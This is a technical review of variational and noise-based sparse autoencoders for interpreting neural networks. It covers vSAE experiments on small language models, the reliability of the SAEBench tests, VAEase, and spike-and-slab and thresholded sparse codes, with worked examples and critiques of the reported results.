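Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition under dropout. They trained small networks on three logical tasks and then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations. From each feature's share of the total activity, pᵢ, they calculated the number of *effective features*:

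F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6.

Dropout reduced F by up to 50%, with the largest effect in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues, who call the result exploratory, suggest that dropout spreads each feature over more neurons, leaving room for fewer features. On this account, dropout reduces superposition but makes individual neurons harder to read. However, F also falls if the same features become less evenly active. The networks' accuracy fell too, so some of the missing features may have been useful.

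A sparse autoencoder might then extract features more easily from a network trained with dropout, even if the network's neurons were more mixed. None of these studies tested this on a language model. In the closest experiment, Bricken and colleagues counted the active neurons in GPT-2 but did not examine what those neurons responded to.

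## Variational sparse autoencoders on language models

Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) added a variational bottleneck to a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations, hoping for cleaner features that would make the model easier to interpret. In August, they reported that the features were no easier to interpret and the reconstructions were worse. In a later paper, Baker and Li applied the same method to a second language model and found a similar result.

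### A sparse autoencoder with a KL term

The group called its model a variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE). The encoder computes a mean μ for each latent, and σ is always 1. As designed, the model adds standard normal noise to every mean, applies Top-K to the results, and passes the code to a linear decoder. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + β · KL

Baker and colleagues expected the noise to push features apart and to organise similar features more coherently if they tend to be active together. They chose a normal prior because it was simple and familiar, and thought the exact choice mattered little.

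The reconstruction error gives little reason to expect the features to move apart. Feature directions in an SAE usually all have length 1. By the formula that Rolínek and colleagues used for VAEs, independent noise of variance σ² on K active latents then adds an average squared error of Kσ², whatever the angles between the features. In a VAE, the noise favours perpendicular decoder columns only because rotating the code changes the columns' lengths, so fixing the lengths removes this effect. The noise can still change which latents Top-K selects, which the calculation does not include.

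The group added Top-K because the KL term did not make the code sparse. *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, a preliminary report from June 2025, describes tests of several priors, such as normal, Laplace and spike-and-slab. All 8,192 latents stayed active despite large changes to the settings.

With a normal prior, the KL penalty shrinks a latent toward zero, but only an L1 penalty can make it exactly zero. Suppose a latent would have the positive value a without any penalty, and moving it to μ adds ½(μ − a)² to the loss. A KL penalty of (β/2)μ² moves the best value to a/(1 + β), which is smaller than a but not zero. An L1 penalty of λ|μ| moves it to a − λ, or to exactly zero if a is smaller than λ. With a = 0.5 and β = λ = 1, the KL penalty leaves the latent at 0.25 and the L1 penalty sets it to zero. Sampling doesn't produce exact zeros either, because a mean plus Gaussian noise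 is almost never exactly zero.

With Top-K, the preliminary report compared KL weights of 30, 1 and 0.01. The lowest weight gave slightly better reconstructions than a plain Top-K SAE, with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.72 against 0.71. That difference is smaller than the variation between successive readings, about 0.02, and a weight of 0.01 is close to no penalty. The variational version did worse than the plain one with two other rules for choosing the active latents, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so K is the average number kept per input. With this rule, the variational version had an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the plain version. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and turns the latent off below that value.

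### The 2025 results

The forum post and the 2025 paper describe nearly the same experiment on different language models and text. In both, the SAEs had 2,048 features and took as input the 512-dimensional activations after the language model's first layer. Training took 20,000 steps on a single consumer graphics card.

| | Forum post | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | gelu-1l (one layer) | Pythia-70M (six layers) |
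| Text | Web text and code | TinyStories, a set of simple short stories |
| Reconstruction | Worse at every K | Slightly worse, with equal explained variance at K = 256 |
| Inspection of features | Plain SAE slightly more interpretable | No large difference |

The group moved to Pythia because a one-layer model can represent little beyond which words tend to occur in pairs and triples. But they also switched from web text and code to simple stories, which cover a much narrower range of concepts, so the features from Pythia may be weaker evidence of how the method handles ordinary language.

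Both versions also measured how much the reconstructions harmed the language model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, define a score for this called *loss recovered*:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the score is 0.9. On Pythia, the plain SAE preserved the model's predictions better at all four values of K, from 64 to 512. According to the paper's benchmark section, the vSAE's reconstructions were slightly closer in direction to the original activations, but the conclusion lists this as another measure on which the vSAE did worse.

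The biggest reported difference was in dead features. A histogram of the features' maximum activations contained 6,970 features for the plain SAE and 1,227 for the vSAE, or 82% fewer. The plain SAE's count can't be right for the dictionary that the paper describes, which has only 2,048 features. It would be possible in the preliminary report's 8,192-feature dictionaries. Elsewhere, the 2025 paper gives 1,153 active features for a plain SAE.

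The forum post has a more detailed count, based on 20,000 activations from gelu-1l. The table shows how many of the 2,048 features were active at least once.

| K | Plain SAE | vSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,551 | 266 |
| 128 | 643 | 502 |
| 256 | 486 | 858 |
| 512 | 543 | 1,366 |

The vSAE had far fewer active features than the plain SAE at K = 64, but more at K = 256 and 512. But other results in the same post show about half of the vSAE's features dead at K = 256, and very few dead in the plain SAE. A count from a small sample misses features that respond to rare text, which may explain some of the disagreement. The vSAE clearly had many dead features in some settings, but the 82% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many.

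### How a KL term can kill features

Both 2025 versions attributed the dead features to the KL term. When Top-K leaves a latent out, changing its mean slightly doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives it no training signal for that input. A plain Top-K SAE then leaves the latent unchanged, but in the variational model the KL term applies to every latent, selected or not, and keeps pulling the unselected means towards zero.

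If training updated the mean directly, with learning rate η, each step would multiply an unselected mean by 1 − ηβ. With ηβ = 0.001, the mean would fall to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps. But the encoder's weights are shared across inputs, so updates from inputs where a latent is useful can offset the shrinkage from inputs where it isn't selected. A rarely selected latent gets few of these updates. Once it is never among the K largest, the reconstruction error can't increase its mean again.

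Dead SAE features resemble collapsed VAE latents, but a collapsed latent still sends noise to the decoder, while a dead feature contributes nothing, so a reader can ignore it. Dead features therefore don't make the remaining ones harder to interpret. They do reduce the number of concepts the dictionary can represent, and the remaining features may have to cover more of them.

### What the features looked like

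To judge interpretability, the group looked at the text that activated individual features. On Pythia, one plain SAE feature responded to expressions of thanks, and one vSAE feature responded to feelings. On gelu-1l, they showed a vSAE feature for location and direction, and a plain SAE feature that responded to expressions of time but also to the word "Christmas". They found most of the features interpretable in both models.

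They also optimised artificial tokens to activate each feature as strongly as possible. These tokens seemed unrelated to the real text that activated the same feature, so a description based on real examples may miss part of what the feature responds to. The group did not score the descriptions by using them to predict activity on new text, as Cunningham and colleagues had done for ordinary SAEs.

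To check whether the features had moved apart, Baker and Li (2025) plotted them with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They thought the vSAE's features looked more spread out and took this as support for their hypothesis. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours and can distort the distances between groups.

In the forum post, Baker and colleagues measured the separation between features more directly, by calculating the cosine similarity of the decoder directions for each pair of active features. This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At K = 64 the average was 0.0058 for the vSAE and 0.0001 for the plain SAE, so the vSAE's features were slightly less separated, if anything. Both averages are tiny. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 or −0.04,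 and positive and negative values cancel in the average. At K = 512 the two models' averages were nearly the same.

### Better scores on two tests

The vSAE did better than the plain SAE on two SAEBench tests of whether concepts have separate features. Both tests train *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a concept, and then set chosen latents to zero to see how the probes' accuracy changes.

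Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong cue. Suppose all the doctors in its training examples are men and everyone else is a woman. The probe can then use gender to recognise doctors. The test removes the N latents most strongly associated with gender and measures the probe's accuracy on balanced data. The score is the resulting gain in accuracy divided by the original gap between the biased probe and an unbiased one. If the biased probe is right 65% of the time, the unbiased probe 95%, and the biased probe 74% after the removal, the score is 9/30, or 0.3.

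Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It removes the N latents that matter most to one profession. The score is the drop in that profession's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. For example, if accuracy drops by 12 percentage points for that probe and by an average of 2 for the others, the score is 0.10.

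Karvonen and colleagues designed both tests to check whether a small group of latents captures a concept completely and whether different concepts use different groups. They set latents to zero because removing a concept requires finding all the latents that carry it. This is more demanding than steering a model, for which changing a few important latents may be enough.

On SCR, the plain SAE's score fell steeply at around N = 32, while the vSAE's peaked at around N = 64. On TPP, the plain SAE peaked at around N = 8, and the vSAE reached a higher peak near N = 64. Removing latents from the plain SAE had a larger effect on the intended profession but also did more damage to the other professions.

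In the 2025 paper, Baker and Li interpreted these results as evidence of more independent features. Their reasoning relied partly on misreading N as an activity threshold, with fewer but stronger latents at higher values. In SAEBench, N is the number of latents removed, so a TPP peak near 64 means that the vSAE separated the professions best when the test removed about 64 latents, compared with about 8 for the plain SAE. The higher peak favours the vSAE, but a concept spread over 64 latents is harder for a person to examine than one that uses 8. Karvonen and colleagues focused on N = 20 as a practical number to analyse by hand.

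Baker and Li attributed the gains to the KL term, reasoning that sampling was only a technique for making training possible. But sampling, as designed, also adds noise to the code, which could have its own effects. In their published equations, the plain SAE also passes its latents through a ReLU before Top-K and has an L1 penalty, while the vSAE has neither. In their conclusion, Baker and Li more cautiously suggested that the better scores came from the smaller number of live features.

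### How the penalty can split a feature

Neither 2025 version tested a model with only the noise or only the KL term, so we can't tell from the results which was responsible. With σ fixed at 1, the KL term is ½‖μ‖², an *L2 penalty* (a penalty on the sum of squares).

This penalty has an effect that is unhelpful for interpretation. Suppose the activation contains a component of size c along one direction. A single latent can represent it with a value of c, at a cost proportional to c². Two latents with the same direction can represent it with c/2 each. The reconstruction is identical, but the cost is

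(c/2)² + (c/2)² = c²/2

Splitting an activation c evenly between two identical latents halves the squared penalty from c² to c²/2, so training favours duplicate latents. With n identical latents, the penalty falls to c²/n. An L1 penalty stays the same after the split, since |c/2| + |c/2| = |c|.

Top-K limits this splitting because every duplicate takes one of the K places. There may be few places to spare at K = 64, but there are many at K = 512. This could help explain why the vSAE in the forum post had more active features as K increased, although other differences between the two models may also have contributed. Duplicates would also fit the TPP peak near K = 64, because a test that removes a concept has to remove all its copies. Someone reading the code would see several features with the same meaning. Each might be interpretable, but changing one would have less effect than its description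 suggests.

### What noise can do to the Top-K selection

Sampling could cause a separate problem, because Top-K selects latents after the noise is added. If the means of 2,048 latents follow a standard normal distribution and K is 256, the latents on either side of the cutoff are typically about 0.002 apart. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it easily reverses their order. Many latents further from the cutoff change places too.

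If the same token passed through this model twice, about 91 of the 256 active latents would be the same both times, compared with 32 for two random sets of this size. If the means varied three times as much, about 180 would stay the same. The stability of the selection depends on how large the means are relative to the noise, and the KL term reduces it by pulling the means towards zero. The vSAE's reconstructions on Pythia were only slightly worse than the plain SAE's, so its real selection may have been more stable than in this example.

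If noise changed which features were selected for a token, the sampled codes would be hard to interpret. Even someone who knew what a feature represented could not reliably predict whether it would be active for that token. Using the means without noise would make the selection repeatable, but the decoder would still have been trained on partly random selections.

Top-K also makes the noise worse by favouring latents whose noise happens to be positive. Suppose all 2,048 latents have a mean of zero and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 256 largest will have an average value of about 1.65, and the decoder will process them as if 256 features were strongly active. Their average squared value is about 2.9, compared with 1 if the model had chosen the latents before adding the noise. The capacity formula for a noisy latent leaves out this effect because it assumes that the decoder always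 receives the latent.

Changing the selection rule would not solve this problem. BatchTopK also ranks noisy values against one another, and because its cutoff applies to a whole batch, even more latents fall near it. JumpReLU compares each latent only with its own threshold, so noise in one can't displace another, but noise can still lift a latent over its threshold and change how many are on. If 2,048 latents should be off and their thresholds are two standard deviations of noise above their means, about 47 will turn on by chance. At one standard deviation, about 325 will. Higher thresholds would prevent this, but they would also remove weak signals.

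### How far the results generalise

The 2025 experiments used one layer from each of two small language models. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing SAEs with 20 to 200 active latents, because earlier work found the most interpretable features in that range. Only two of the four values of K, 64 and 128, fall within it. At K = 512, each token activates a quarter of the dictionary.

A smaller K would not necessarily make the selection more stable. In the example with normally distributed means, only about 5 of the 32 active latents would be the same on both passes at K = 32. In a real model, however, the few strongest latents may be much stronger than the rest, so they would be selected despite the noise.

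It also matters where the noise is added. The vSAE adds noise before it selects latents, so the noise affects both which latents are active and how strong they are. A model could instead select latents by their means and add noise only to those it keeps. The selection would then be the same on every pass for a given input, and the noise would limit only the precision of the latents' values. Other designs, such as VAEase, use the noise to determine which latents are active. The vSAE's disappointing results therefore don't rule out every sparse autoencoder with a stochastic code.

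### How reliable the two favourable scores are

Inspection of the features showed no advantage for the vSAE, so the claim that variational training separates concepts better depends mainly on SCR and TPP. The comparison on these tests may have been unfair because the two models had different numbers of live features. Removing 50 features eliminates 10% of a dictionary with 500 live features, but only 2.5% of one with 2,000. A fairer comparison would match the number of live features.

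The tests may also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited several parts of SAEBench, which Chanin helped create. The audit measured how much scores vary across repeated tests of the same SAE. It also checked whether scores improve during training and whether they agree with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data.

For the last of these, Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin measured the true quality of each SAE as the average cosine similarity between its feature directions and the best-matching real ones. The table gives each test's rank correlation with this measure and the smallest difference between two SAEs that one run of the test can reliably detect. That difference was calculated with Chanin's formula from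 five repeated tests of a large SAE on the language model Gemma 2.

| Latents removed | SCR: correlation | SCR: reliable difference | TPP: correlation | TPP: reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | 0.031 | −0.03 | 0.039 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.063 | +0.46 | 0.086 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.086 | +0.60 | 0.039 |

A lead smaller than these limits may be only random variation. The limits are a rough guide because they come from a different SAE than Baker and Li's, and averaging several runs would lower them. But averaging can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. At N = 50, close to where the vSAE had its clearest advantage in 2025, SCR had a correlation of −0.31 with true quality, so a higher score was, if anything, a sign of a worse SAE.

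SCR also underrated an SAE that Chanin built with exactly the right latent directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features. At N = 10, the usual setting, this SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five trained SAEs.

Another problem appeared when Chanin tracked four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training on a real language model, Gemma 2. With 500 latents removed, the SCR and TPP scores both fell as training continued, as if the SAEs were getting worse. With 10 removed, TPP improved for all four SAEs, but SCR declined for two.

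SCR and TPP can still detect a badly broken decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent had the wrong one, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. Automated interpretability scores did not change, because they depend only on when a latent is active. But SCR and TPP are poor at ranking SAEs that work reasonably well, which is what Baker and Li used them for. The audit itself is limited, since it followed training on only one language model and used one family of artificial data.

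Chanin recommends against using either test to compare SAEs. The most reliable alternative in the audit was a larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 data sets to check how well a few latents can identify a concept. Even this test had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design.

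## Codes in which noise decides which latents are on

A vSAE adds noise to all its latents and then keeps only the largest, so which latents are active depends partly on chance. In a later version of their paper, Baker and Li found that two noisy passes over the same token activated sets of latents that overlapped little more than random sets would. They suggested tying the noise to the decision to switch a latent on. VAEase, the most developed model of this kind, uses the amount of noise in each latent to switch it on or off.

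### The same latents for every input

Lu, Zhu and colleagues designed VAEase to combine the strengths of VAEs and SAEs (*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, 2025). In a VAE, a latent that is off (σ ≈ 1) still sends noise to the decoder. If the decoder is linear and multiplies this latent by a column w, the noise adds an average of ‖w‖² to the squared error. The decoder can avoid this error only by shrinking w to zero, but because it uses the same w for every input, that would also disable the latent on inputs where it is on.

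Suppose a latent would help to reconstruct texts about sport, which make up 1% of the data. If σ is 1 for all the other texts, noise from this latent degrades their reconstructions. If σ is 0.1 for every text, there is little noise, but the KL term adds at least 1.81 nats per text to the loss, even though 99% of the texts don't need the latent. A VAE therefore tends to keep a latent on for all inputs or for none, which Lu and colleagues call fixed sparsity. A more complex decoder could learn to use some latents to determine which others to ignore, but they argue that it would also overfit easily.

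An SAE doesn't have this problem, because its inactive latents are zero and can't disturb the reconstruction. Its weakness is the sparsity penalty. With an L1 penalty, the model can halve all its latents and double the decoder's weights, which halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers prevent this by penalising or fixing the size of the weights, which adds another design choice. L1 also penalises large values more than small ones, although the aim is to limit how many latents are active, not how large they are. Penalties that come closer to counting active latents are harder to optimise, and Top-K uses the same number of latents for simple and complex inputs.

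### A gate made from the noise level

VAEase keeps the VAE's encoder, sampling step and KL term. It changes only what the decoder receives:

z̃ = (1 − σ) · z, where z = μ + σε

When σ is 1, the decoder receives exactly zero, as it would from an inactive SAE latent. When σ is close to 0, it receives almost exactly μ. In the example, the sport latent could have μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for a text about football, so the decoder would receive 1.8 on average, with noise of standard deviation 0.09. For a text about cooking, the decoder would receive zero, and the column w could stay as it is.

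The noise that reaches the decoder has variance σ²(1 − σ)², which is zero at σ = 0 and σ = 1 and largest at σ = ½. (Lu and colleagues' appendix gives σ²(1 − σ²), which is also zero at 0 and 1.) The encoder computes σ deterministically, so the same input always switches on the same latents, unlike in a vSAE.

Lu and colleagues also considered giving the decoder σ as well as z. They rejected this because the model could then ignore z and encode the whole input in the values of σ, while adding little to the KL term.

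The KL term also explains why few latents stay on. VAEase learns the variance γ that the decoder assumes for the reconstruction error, and the σ² of an active latent shrinks in proportion to γ. Each active latent therefore adds roughly ½ log(1/γ) nats to the KL term, or 4.6 nats at γ = 0.0001, while an inactive one adds nothing. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calls the KL term a coding rate, and here that rate is nearly proportional to the number of active latents. Shrinking a latent and enlarging the decoder's weights doesn't help, because σ would have to shrink too to keep the same precision, and each halving of σ adds 0.69 nats.

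### Recovering the dimension of the data

Lu and colleagues' main theorem concerns data that lie on several *manifolds*, which are flat or curved surfaces of any dimension. For instance, images of a handwritten 1 might vary in fewer ways than images of a handwritten 8, and so lie on a manifold of lower dimension. The theorem assumes that VAEase has at least as many latents as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions. As γ approaches zero, the reconstruction error of the best possible VAEase also approaches zero. For almost every input, the number of active latents equals the dimension of that input's manifold.

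They also prove that an ordinary VAE can't always do this. On data from three separate four-dimensional manifolds, it tends to use all twelve latents for every input.

The theorem is about the best possible solution, which training may not find. Lu and colleagues address this with a second result for a much simpler model, where the decoder's directions are known and perpendicular, and the model learns only how much to scale each one. For a single input, VAEase then has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, while an SAE can have 2ᵈ local minima for data with d dimensions, or 1,024 when d = 10. But this result assumes the directions are known, and finding them is the main task of an SAE on a language model.

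The theorem also does not establish what each latent means. If four latents describe a four-dimensional manifold, rotating them still gives four active latents and the same reconstructions. A code can therefore have the right number of active latents and still mix several factors in each.

### Results on artificial and real data

Lu and colleagues first compared VAEase with a VAE and three SAEs on two artificial data sets. One SAE used an L1 penalty, one a logarithmic penalty and one Top-K. The first data set had three flat four-dimensional subspaces in a 40-dimensional space. The second had four curved manifolds, with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, in a 100-dimensional space. All the models reconstructed the data almost perfectly. The table gives the number of active latents for each manifold.

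| Model | Flat subspaces | Curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True dimension | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| SAE, L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| SAE, logarithmic | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| SAE, Top-K | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |

On the flat subspaces, the VAE used about twelve latents, the number the theory predicts. The Top-K model could use only four latents per input, but it used different ones for different points in the same subspace. Lu and colleagues averaged each latent's activity over a whole subspace before counting, so they counted as many as ten for Top-K. The count therefore favors consistency as well as sparsity, and consistency would also help a person trying to read the code.

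They then used images, activations from a Pythia language model and text embeddings of Yelp reviews. For these data, they tuned the penalties of the first two SAEs so that their errors roughly matched those of the VAE-based models, and then counted the active latents per input.

| Model | Clothing images: error | Active | Language model: error | Active | Embeddings: error | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
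| SAE, L1 | 8.69 | 19.0 | 46.2 | 38.2 | 0.224 | 61.9 |
| SAE, logarithmic | 8.95 | 17.8 | 45.1 | 58.2 | 0.230 | 56.0 |
| SAE, Top-K | 8.11 | 15.0 | 45.1 | 30.0 | 0.217 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 8.42 | 18.1 | 48.0 | 87.9 | 0.277 | 90.0 |
| VAEase | 8.39 | 12.4 | 39.5 | 22.5 | 0.187 | 16.7 |

On the language-model activations, VAEase had a 12% lower error than Top-K with 25% fewer active latents. Lu and colleagues suggest that Top-K did worse because it had to use 30 latents for every input. BatchTopK and JumpReLU relax this rule, but they weren't among the baselines. On handwritten digits, the two methods were about level. VAEase had an error of 9.71 with 16.2 active latents, and Top-K had an error of 10.1 with 16.0.

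In another test, Lu and colleagues trained an image generator with 16 random inputs, so its pictures of digits could vary in at most 16 dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.9 dimensions, while two methods based on diffusion models estimated 106 and 170.

These are strong results for sparsity, but Lu and colleagues did not measure interpretability. They reasoned that fewer active latents are easier to explain, but did not study explanations of the language model. Their language-model test also used only 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations, while SAEs for interpretability usually have far more. Each latent may therefore have to cover several concepts, even if few latents are active at once.

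The noise doesn't limit how much information an active latent can carry either, because σ shrinks with γ and the latent's capacity grows without bound. Different ranges of a single latent's values could then have different meanings. VAEase solves the problem of selecting latents, but it doesn't make each one a tight bottleneck.

One small test compared the sets of active latents for pairs of images. On the clothing images, the sets differed by 2.1 latents on average when the two images showed different types of clothing and by 0.7 when they showed the same type. For digits, the averages were only 0.5 for different digits and 0.3 for the same digit, so nearly all the digits used the same latents. The selection was therefore somewhat related to the labels, but this doesn't show what any particular latent means.

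### Random switches

VAEase switches its latents on and off predictably, but other models do so randomly, often using a *spike-and-slab* distribution. A latent with this distribution is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise takes a value from a continuous distribution (the slab). *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a variational autoencoder that uses such a distribution for both the prior and the posterior. The KL term can then favor latents that are exactly zero, which it can't do with a normal prior.

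A strict on-off choice has no useful gradient, so training needs an approximation. The *Gumbel-Softmax* method, also called the Concrete distribution, adds random noise to a gate's log-odds of being on, divides by a "temperature" and passes the result through a sigmoid. A high temperature often leaves the gate half open, while a low one nearly always puts it close to 0 or 1 but makes the gradients erratic. The *hard-concrete* gate stretches this value slightly beyond the range 0 to 1 and then clips it back to that range. This allows exact zeros and ones while keeping the gate trainable, as *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains. With a stretch of 0.1 at each end, a temperature of ⅔ and even odds, about 17% of draws are exactly 0 and 17% exactly 1. The training objective can also penalise the probability that each gate is open.

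*SoftSAE* (2026) uses a soft version of Top-K without random noise and reports that when gates are partly open, information can pass through features with tiny but non-zero weights. Its training therefore ends with ordinary Top-K. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that hard-concrete gates on the weights of a small language model gave a slightly higher loss than Top-K at every level of sparsity. That test concerned weights, so latents might behave differently.

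Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, avoided partly open gates. Their encoder gives each latent a mean μ and a noise scale b, and the model draws a sample s from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. If s lies within a distance λ of μ, the latent is set to exactly zero. Otherwise the model moves s towards μ by λ and passes it on. They prove that the result has a spike-and-slab distribution in which the latent is on with probability

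exp(−λ/b)

For the latent to be on 10% of the time, λ has to be 2.3 times b. The mean doesn't appear in the formula, so a latent with a large μ and little noise is almost always off. More noise switches a latent on, the opposite of its effect in VAEase. This makes the latents awkward to interpret, because one that is reliably on also has a noisy value. With λ = 1, a latent that is on 90% of the time needs b = 9.5. Fallah and Rozell also tried letting the encoder choose λ for each input, which weakens the link between being on and being noisy.

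The threshold blocks the gradient, so training passed the gradient back as if the threshold weren't there. Training also drew up to 20 samples for each input and used only the one with the best objective value. Choosing the best sample favours latents that already work well, whereas averaging over all the samples would develop many different latents for the same input.

They tested the method on small patches of natural images, with 256 latents and a linear decoder. The baseline was FISTA, a noise-free algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each patch separately. The loss in the table combines squared error with penalties on the code and the decoder's weights. The variational models used 20 samples.

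| Method | Loss | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA | 101 | 88 |
| Gaussian VAE | 1,350 | 736 |
| Laplace VAE | 579 | 534 |
| Spike-and-slab with Gumbel-Softmax | 239 | 196 |
| Thresholded Gaussian | 230 | 176 |
| Thresholded Laplace | 194 | 191 |

Thresholding was better than Gumbel-Softmax on both measures and much better than the codes without exact zeros. Most of the dictionary entries it learned looked like small edge detectors. With a single sample per input, only the thresholded Laplace model learned such entries.

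FISTA still had about half the loss of the best noisy code and less than half the total correlation. Noise may not account for the whole gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE's encoder as a fast approximation to the kind of search FISTA does, and approximating adds error of its own. Comparing the thresholded model with a noise-free encoder would have separated the effect of noise from that of approximation.

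Because the switches are random, Fallah and Rozell also checked whether repeated passes over the same patch used the same latents. Training on the best sample made the sets of latents more consistent than averaging did, and it produced fewer duplicate dictionary entries. But the sets still vary by chance. For example, a latent that is on half the time is on in both passes in only a third of the pairs in which it is on at least once.

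Fallah and Rozell compared a Gaussian VAE with thresholded sparse codes on photographs of celebrities, using 512 latents, and estimated the picture each latent represented. Many of the Gaussian VAE's pictures were noise, while those from the sparse codes looked like parts or properties of faces. For selected labelled attributes, the pictures from the best-matching sparse latents resembled the attribute. Fallah and Rozell made these judgements themselves and had no one else name the latents.

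### Priors with built-in correlations

The models so far change how a latent switches on. A model can also change which combinations of latents are likely under its prior. A standard prior treats latents as independent, so it penalises a model for representing correlated factors, such as height and foot length, with separate latents. A prior with the same correlation would remove this penalty. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* argues that ordinary SAEs also assume independence and split up visual concepts as a result.

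The vSAE group tested correlated priors on artificial data in June 2025. They generated sets of 10,000 points from features with known correlations, including one set with three features correlated at 0.8. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty, and VAEs with 32 latents, a linear decoder and a diagonal posterior. One VAE had an independent prior, and the other learned its prior's correlations during training.

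The group reported that the correlated prior recovered the features far more cleanly than the independent one. Its published figures can't confirm this, because they have a single VAE column that doesn't separate the two priors. They also give reconstruction errors and numbers of active latents, which don't show how closely the learned features match the true ones. The VAE's error was 22% to 33% lower than the SAE's, but this may be because it had more active latents (12 to 15, compared with 8 to 12).

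Learning the correlations also can't make a linear model fit the data better, because a model with prior covariance LLᵀ and decoder W generates the same data as one with an independent prior and decoder WL. Any preference for the true features would therefore have to come from the diagonal posterior. Fixing the correlations at their true values would help more, but someone would need to know them in advance. Even then, one could undo the correlations, rotate the code and restore them, much as in the proof of the impossibility theorem.

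### Probing and automated explanations

Noise can also affect which features turn on when it is added to the training text rather than the code. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced words or parts of words in the text while training SAEs. They wanted to reduce *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for animals might stay off whenever a feature for dogs is on, so describing it as an animal feature would wrongly predict that it responds to dogs. Random replacement breaks up the word combinations that cause this. It reduced absorption and improved probing across several SAE designs and levels of sparsity.

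In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested both random selection and automated explanations, though on different models. They were concerned that a feature's strength can carry extra meanings. One feature they found responded strongly inside Python comments and weakly in unrelated text. They therefore set every active feature to 1 and trained the resulting codes on two small language models. Most of the models they trained were *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

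In one version, they used Gumbel-Softmax noise to select the features. The noise made training with Top-K unstable, so they divided the features into K groups and selected one from each. On sparse probing at four layers, this version scored 69.5, 67.6, 68.7 and 76.8, compared with 64.5, 66.9, 68.2 and 76.4 for the noise-free binary version. Only the first difference is large relative to the variation between runs, and the switch from Top-K to groups could have caused it, rather than the noise. After extra training, the noise-free version was slightly ahead at the other three layers.

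A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used it to judge whether marked words in other text would activate the feature. On the smaller language model, binary features scored at least as well as continuous ones when every feature counted equally, but often scored worse when features were weighted by how often they were active. Some binary features were active on over half of all words and had no clear meaning, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once hidden in weak activations had moved into these binary features.

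In a single run on the larger language model, binary features scored higher on both counts, with 0.80 against 0.66 after weighting by frequency. But even a perfect score could be misleading, as one feature with such a score, described as responding to the verb "search" and its variants, stayed off for some uses of the word. The binary codes also reconstructed less accurately, and Quirke and colleagues don't recommend them for most purposes. They scored explanations only for features selected without noise, so these scores don't show whether random selection makes a feature easier to explain.
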